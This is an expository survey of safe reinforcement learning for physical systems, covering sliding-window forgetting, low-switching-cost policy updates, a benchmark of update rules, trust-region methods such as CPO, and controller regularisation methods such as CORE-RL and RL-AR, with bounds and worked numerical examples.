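Old data can mislead a learned dynamics model when the robot changes. If a car's brakes work at full strength for 100 episodes and at half strength for the next 10, an average over all 110 episodes gives an estimated strength of 0.95. A confidence interval extending $1/\sqrt{n}$ on each side runs from 0.86 to 1.05, although the true strength is now 0.5. Even a pessimistic planner, which uses the lower bound, would greatly underestimate the stopping distance. The last ten episodes alone give the correct estimate, with a wider interval of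 0.18 to 0.82.

Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, compare two ways of forgetting. One deletes all data at regular intervals, and the other keeps a sliding window of recent episodes. If the learner keeps at most $p$ episodes and the dynamics change by a total of $P_K$ over $K$ episodes, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{p}} + p^{3/2}P_K,$$

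ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the model. The first term is the cost of having few data, and the second is the cost of using old ones. If the system changes by $v$ in every episode, the best window is $p = 1/\sqrt{3v}$. This is 10 episodes for $v = 1/300$, and 100 episodes if the drift is a hundred times slower. With steady drift, the bound on regret per episode doesn't shrink to zero, because the learner always has something new to learn.

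Deleting all data could itself cause variability, because the model's uncertainty returns to its starting level and the exploration bonus may make the robot explore again after every reset. In simulation, Iten and colleagues also moved the parameters of the policy and model networks 20% of the way towards new random values at regular intervals, which changes the policy directly. A sliding window removes old data more gradually.

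In a test of the reset method, a real remote-controlled car had to turn and park. At full throttle, it did this best by sliding into place. The maximum throttle fell gradually from episode 14, so the car had to learn to park normally. After 30 episodes, the learner that reset its data could still park, while one that kept all its data could not. The reward curves average six runs, so they show that the new behaviour was better but not how smoothly the car adopted it in each run.

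This experiment had no cost limit. Adding one would be difficult, because a prior policy that was safe when learning began may become unsafe as the machine wears. A method like SOOPER would then switch to a policy that no longer protects the robot.

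## Changing the policy less often or in smaller steps

A learner that has to keep adapting can still limit how often its policy changes and how far the policy moves each time. If the policy changes $N$ times during training, and no change shifts the expected cost by more than $J$, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big|V_c(\pi_{k+1}) - V_c(\pi_k)\big| \le NJ.$$

A policy can change by the same total amount in ten steps of size 1 or a thousand steps of size 0.01, but these suit different systems. A hospital needs few changes if experts must approve every new treatment rule. Small changes are necessary for a drone whose backup controller works only near its usual speed.

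### Replanning when the data have doubled

OptCMDP replans before every episode, although one more episode usually adds very little to the data. Low-switching algorithms replan only after collecting enough new data to justify it. In problems with few states, they commonly replan whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

Suppose a learner visits a single state-action pair once per episode for 1,000 episodes. It replans after visits 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, which is 10 times instead of 1,000. A million visits would lead to only 20 replans. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, each combination has its own counter, so the number of changes is at most

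$$N \le SAH\,(1+\log_2 K).$$

For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this bound allows up to 8,000 policy changes in a million episodes. In runs shorter than about 5,000 episodes, the bound exceeds the number of episodes, so it does not rule out a policy change in every episode.

If the algorithm replans only when any action's count doubles, the current plan always uses more than half of the data for each action, so its confidence widths are less than $\sqrt 2$ times what the newest data would give. The part of the regret bound that comes from these widths therefore rises by at most about 41%.

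Large problems need a different measure of information. Suppose $m$ known features describe each state and action, as a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of length at most 1. For each step of the episode, the learner keeps a data matrix

$$\Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\text{past episodes}} \phi(s_h,a_h)\,\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top,$$

and replans when the determinant of one of these matrices has doubled. With a single feature that always equals 1, the determinant is one plus the number of visits, so the rule is nearly the same as before. With $m$ features, the determinant after $K$ episodes is at most $(1+K/m)^m$. It can therefore double at most $m\log_2(1+K/m)$ times at each step. For 5 features and 10 steps, that allows about 880 changes in a million episodes, however many states there are.

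### How few changes are enough

*A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process with Low Switching* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that replans when the information in some direction of the feature space has doubled. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{m^3H^4K}$, the same as for an earlier algorithm that changes its policy in every episode, but it needs only about $mH\log K$ changes. *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs* (Qiao, Yin and Wang, 2023) uses the determinant rule and reduces the regret to order $\sqrt{m^2H^4K}$ with the same number of changes. For finite problems, the method of Gao and colleagues needs about $SAH\log K$ changes.

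No algorithm can manage with far fewer policy changes. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) counts every state and step at which the chosen action changes, so one new policy can add many changes to the count. If an algorithm makes at most $HSA/2$ such changes, its regret on some problem is at least $KH/4$, equivalent to losing a quarter of the maximum reward in every episode. Intuitively, a learner has to try each action at least once in each state and step. For whole-policy changes in problems with features, Qiao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $mH$, which the best algorithms match to within a factor of $\log K$.

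An engineer may instead have a fixed budget of $B$ changes. Wang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation under Adaptivity Constraints*, show that over $T = KH$ steps the budget multiplies the regret bound by

$$\left(1+\frac{T}{mH}\right)^{mH/(2B)}.$$

This factor is $\sqrt e$ (about 1.65) with a budget of $mH\ln(1+T/(mH))$, and $e^5$ (about 148) with a tenth of that budget.

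Wang and colleagues also analyse a schedule fixed in advance, which needs about $\sqrt{K/m}$ policy changes. For 5 features, 10 steps and a billion episodes, that is about 14,000 changes, compared with 1,150 for the adaptive rule, ignoring constants. For a million episodes, the fixed schedule needs about 450 and the adaptive rule 800. On runs of realistic length, a fixed schedule may therefore need no more changes than the adaptive rule.

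*Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a logarithmic number of policy changes with a shorter initial period before the regret bound applies. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) reviews work extending infrequent policy changes to much broader classes of models.

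### Adding a cost limit

All these bounds are for problems without a cost limit, and most cover only deterministic policies, whereas the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. Liu and colleagues' 2026 algorithm for CMDPs does use the doubling rule, mainly because it makes the proof tighter, but their theorems bound only weak regret and weak violation.

Before each episode, the algorithm runs many primal-dual updates inside the estimated model, always starting from a multiplier of zero, and mixes the resulting policies. If every episode starts in the same state, the mixture can therefore change only when the model does, which happens at most $SAH(1+\log_2 K)$ times. The machine's behaviour can still vary between episodes, as with any mixture policy. None of these algorithms has a bound on both switching cost and strong violation.

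Liu and colleagues also estimate transition probabilities only from data collected since the last update. When a visit count doubles from $n$ to $2n$, the new estimate uses the latest $n$ visits, while the old one used the $n/2$ visits before them. The typical change in the estimate is then about 2.4 times as large as if the learner pooled all its data, so each rare update is more likely to be large.

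### Rare changes can still be large

Rare updates, like a dwell time, can keep a bad policy running. In the two-policy example, the doubling rule kept the unsafe policy for nine more episodes, with one visit to the uncertain action in each. If that action came up only once in 100 episodes, the nine visits would take about 900 episodes, unless another count doubled first. The length of a fixed interval doesn't depend on the data. With an interval of 1,000 episodes, a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.2 in each episode adds 200 to the strong violation before the learner can replace it.

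Updating less often doesn't stop a Lagrange multiplier from cycling either. Suppose that in the game $\min_x\max_y xy$, the learner replaces ten steps of 0.1 with a single step of 1 every ten episodes, updating $x$ first and then $y$. Starting from $x=0$ and $y=1$, the values of $x$ are $-1, -1, 0, 1, 1, 0$, and then repeat. The policy changes a tenth as often but still swings between the same extremes, in larger jumps.

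### A benchmark of update rules

The theory leaves out constants, which can determine whether a rule is useful in practice. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021) compared several rules on neural-network policies in *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning*. In each run, one copy of the policy controlled the system while a second copy kept training, and the rule determined when the second replaced the first.

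The simplest rule replaced the policy every 1,000 steps. Another replaced it when the two copies chose different enough actions, and a third when the networks' internal features had diverged enough. Two more rules came from the theory. One replaced the policy when a visit count reached a power of two, and the other when the smallest eigenvalue of a data matrix doubled. The tests covered a simulation of sepsis treatment, 56 Atari games and six simulated robots, with three seeds each.

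The score for a task is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a rule reduced the number of changes. It is zero if the reward was more than 20% worse than with unrestricted updates. A thousandfold reduction gives a score of 6.91.

| Update rule | Sepsis | Atari | Simulated robots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network features have drifted apart | 9.63 | 3.61 | 8.20 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 6.91 | 3.15 | 6.91 |
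| Information matrix | 8.88 | 2.11 | 4.83 |
| Actions differ | 4.16 | 2.82 | 3.45 |
| Visit counts | 0.00 | 1.81 | 1.92 |

The fixed interval beat both theory-based rules on every task except sepsis, where the information matrix did better. That exception is weak evidence, since even a random policy averaged a reward of 13 out of a possible 15. Visit counts barely reduced policy changes on this task, probably because a patient's 46 clinical measurements almost never repeat, so nearly every visit is a first visit and triggers an update.

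On the simulated robots, the feature rule changed the policy least often, but changing it at fixed intervals produced the smallest fluctuations in the learning curves. The rule based on differences in actions made training the least stable. On the Atari game Pong, the share of states in which the policy chose a different action varied widely even after single updates, which makes that share a poor trigger for changing the policy.

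None of the tasks had a cost limit, and the score doesn't measure how large each change was. The results therefore support using a simple schedule to reduce the number of policy changes, but not to keep a machine safe.

### Waiting until an update is likely to help

A timetable can also take into account the risk that a new policy is worse than the old one. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, choose update times in advance to maximise average performance, subject to a budget on the expected number of harmful updates. In their mathematical model, performance improves by $\mu$ per period on average, with random variation $\sigma$. After a wait of $\tau$ periods, the chance that the new policy is worse is

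$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu\sqrt{\tau}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu/\sigma = 0.5$, a wait of 4 periods gives a 16% chance of harm and a wait of 16 periods gives 2.3%. Over 144 periods, updating every 4 periods would cause about 5.7 harmful updates, compared with 0.2 for every 16. The best waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the strictness, so a much stricter budget requires only a moderately longer wait.

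In a synthetic test where improvement was fast and reliable, Zhou and colleagues limited the expected number of harmful updates to 0.01. Their schedule achieved 82% of the gain from updating at every opportunity, compared with 53% for the best fixed interval. They also tested schedules on data from a large stroke trial.

Two of the method's assumptions are doubtful for a robot. The first is that later policies are better on average, which fails if a multiplier is cycling. The second is that the choice of deployed policy doesn't affect the training data, but a robot learns from the episodes that policy produces. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the budget limits the number of harmful updates but not how much harm each one does.

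### Trust regions and Constrained Policy Optimization

A trust region limits the size of each update. Achiam and colleagues combined this idea with a cost limit in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO. In each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that satisfies two conditions. *TRC* (2023), which builds on the method, restates them for problems with no fixed end. For episodes of $H$ steps they become

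$$V_c(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h|s_h)}{\pi_k(a_h|s_h)}\,A_c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le d, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_k(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\big] \le \delta.$$

Here $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra cost of taking action $a$ once instead of following $\pi_k$. The first condition keeps the estimated cost of the new policy within the limit. The second keeps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies below $\delta$.

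Unlike a bound on violation, a trust region directly limits the jump in expected cost. An average divergence of $\delta$ means that the policies differ by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ on average, in the measure $W$ used for policy churn. Each different action can change the total cost by at most $H$, and there are $H$ steps, so

$$\big|V_c(\pi_{k+1}) - V_c(\pi_k)\big| \le H^2\sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

With 10 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 7.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Guaranteeing jumps of at most 1 would require $\delta = 0.0002$, which would slow learning accordingly.

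The average divergence can also be small when the policy changes greatly in a rare state. Suppose a drone is just in front of a wall in one step out of 1,000, and brakes there with probability 0.99. If an update lowers this probability to 0.01, the divergence in that state is about 4.5, but the average over all states is only 0.0045, well within a trust region of 0.01. If an episode has 100 steps, the drone faces the wall in about one episode out of ten, so crashes rise from about one in 1,000 episodes to about one in ten.

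CPO's cost condition would detect the danger if it used exact values. But if the update uses data from 20 episodes, the data have only about a 2% chance of including even one failure to brake at the wall. The update can still change how the policy behaves at the wall, because training on other states affects the network's output there. The new policy may also approach the wall more often than the old one did, which the estimate doesn't account for because it uses the states the old policy visited.

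*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a worst-case bound on this last error and notes that keeping policies safe during training is much harder than making the final policy safe. The exact CPO update also takes a lot of computation, so practical versions use linear approximations of reward and cost. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, point out that these approximations can lead the policy to exceed the limit during training.

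### Smaller steps near the limit

According to *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), policies trained with an ordinary trust region can oscillate around the cost limit. Its method, C-TRPO, builds the trust region entirely inside the set of safe policies, which encourages the policy to move along the boundary instead of straight towards it. In practice C-TRPO relies on approximations, so the policy can still become unsafe. When that happens, according to *CSPO*, C-TRPO temporarily ignores reward and reduces cost within an ordinary trust region. The trust region limits the size of each correction, but the learner may still alternate between pursuing reward and reducing cost.

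Mestres and colleagues instead allow for the curvature of the cost. If $\xi$ is the proposed direction of change in the policy's parameters, it must satisfy

$$\nabla V_c(\pi_k)\cdot\xi + \frac{\kappa}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le \alpha\,\big(d - V_c(\pi_k)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants, though $\kappa$ may also vary with the policy. The quadratic term matters even when the direction seems to leave the cost unchanged. In that case the length of $\xi$ can be at most $\sqrt{2\alpha(d-V_c(\pi_k))/\kappa}$, so reducing the margin from 1 to 0.01 cuts it to a tenth.

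Given enough episodes for each estimate, updating a safe policy produces another safe policy with any probability the engineer chooses. This probability applies to each update, so at 99%, the chance that 100 updates in a row are all safe is only 37% if errors are independent. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 99.95% per update, and therefore more data. The method can reuse episodes from older policies, which makes this more practical on a real machine. So far, Mestres and colleagues have tested it in simulation, on a navigation task and a cart-pole.

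### Pulling the learner towards a trusted controller

A trust region keeps each policy close to the previous one, but many small steps can still lead far away. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, keep every policy close to a fixed controller that engineers already trust. Their method, CORE-RL, averages the two commands:

$$u_k(s) = \frac{1}{1+\omega}\,u_{\text{learned}}(s) + \frac{\omega}{1+\omega}\,u_{\text{trusted}}(s).$$

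With $\omega = 4$, the learned policy has a weight of 20%, so a jump of 0.5 in its command changes the actual command by only 0.1. Cheng and colleagues show that the variance caused by noisy learning updates falls by a factor of $(1+\omega)^2$, which is 25 here.

Averaging the learned command with the trusted controller's command biases the result towards the trusted controller. If that controller sets a drone's thrust to 0.5 and the learned command must lie between 0 and 1, the combined thrust can only range from 0.4 to 0.6, so the drone cannot follow a better policy that needs 0.7. Averaging also assumes that a command between two good ones is also reasonable. When the drone can pass a pillar on either side, averaging the left and right commands would steer it into the pillar.

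CORE-RL can also guarantee stability if the trusted controller is robust to disturbances. The proof treats the learned command as one more disturbance. It shows that the state settles into, and then stays in, a region around the target of radius at most

$$\frac{2}{\sigma}\left(\|P\|\,C_D + \frac{\|PB\|\,C_\pi}{1+\omega}\right).$$

$C_D$ bounds the error in the engineer's model, and $C_\pi$ bounds how far the learned command can differ from the trusted one. The matrix $B$ describes how commands affect the system, and $\sigma$ measures the controller's robustness. The matrix $P$ defines an energy-like quantity, $s^\top P s$, that shrinks whenever the state is outside the region. Raising $\omega$ makes the region smaller, but model error limits how small it can get.

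The same energy-like quantity shrinks under every learned policy that respects the bound $C_\pi$, so the learner doesn't have to keep a policy for any minimum time before changing it, even without resets between episodes. This stability guarantee covers only states in which the trusted controller is stable, and it does not extend to arbitrary cost limits.

Cheng and colleagues tested CORE-RL on three tasks:

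- **Cart-pole.** The trusted controller came from a model with errors of about 60% in mass and length. The best weight was about 4.
- **Car following.** The learner controlled the fourth of five cars, using recordings from an eight-mile stretch of public road. It had to save fuel without colliding, and the best weight was about 5.
- **Racing.** The learner drove a car in the TORCS simulator and tried to reduce its lap time.

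With five or six runs per setting, moderate weights gave higher rewards and much lower variance than DDPG alone. Larger weights reduced the variance further but lowered the reward. Training the learner to imitate the trusted controller first and then letting it learn freely did not have the same benefit on the cart-pole. The variance was calculated across all episodes from all runs, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from smaller changes within each run.

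### A weight that depends on the state

A constant weight restricts the learner as much in familiar states as in unfamiliar ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tried a weight that rises when the learner predicts future rewards badly. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, go further and learn the weight itself. Their method, RL-AR, uses

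$$u(s) = \beta(s)\,u_{\text{trusted}}(s) + \big(1-\beta(s)\big)\,u_{\text{learned}}(s).$$

At first $\beta(s)$ is close to 1 everywhere, so the trusted controller makes almost every decision. That controller uses an approximate model to plan several steps ahead within the safety bounds. As data accumulate, the algorithm adjusts $\beta(s)$ to increase the estimated reward. If the learned policy converges to a unique best policy, $\beta(s)$ can fall to zero, which removes the bias that a constant weight would cause.

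Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR on four simulated systems: blood glucose control with insulin alone, blood glucose control with insulin and glucagon, a chemical reactor, and a cart-pole. An episode failed as soon as any state crossed a safety bound, which is stricter than a limit on expected cost. The table shows the number of failures in the first 100 episodes, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Insulin | Insulin and glucagon | Reactor | Cart-pole |
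|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RL-AR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trusted controller alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trusted controller plus learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| SAC, with no safety constraint | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

CPO and SAC started without the approximate model, so the table exaggerates RL-AR's advantage over them. Training them in that model first reduced their failures but did not eliminate them. The comparison with the learned correction is fairer, because that method also started from the trusted controller. It added the learner's command at full strength and failed on every task.

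RL-AR had no failures in 500 episodes per task, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.6% early in training. Its final rewards were higher than the trusted controller's and at least as high as SAC's. Its reward varied somewhat, and briefly fell below the trusted controller's on the reactor and the cart-pole.

RL-AR's safety depends heavily on its approximate model. In a separate insulin test, it began to fail when two of the patient's parameters were at or below three eighths of their assumed values. The trusted controller caused these failures because its predictions were wrong. The learned weight $\beta(s)$ is also a weak point. Because a neural network represents it, training on common states can also lower the weight in a rare, dangerous state, and RL-AR does not limit how far the weight can fall in a single update.
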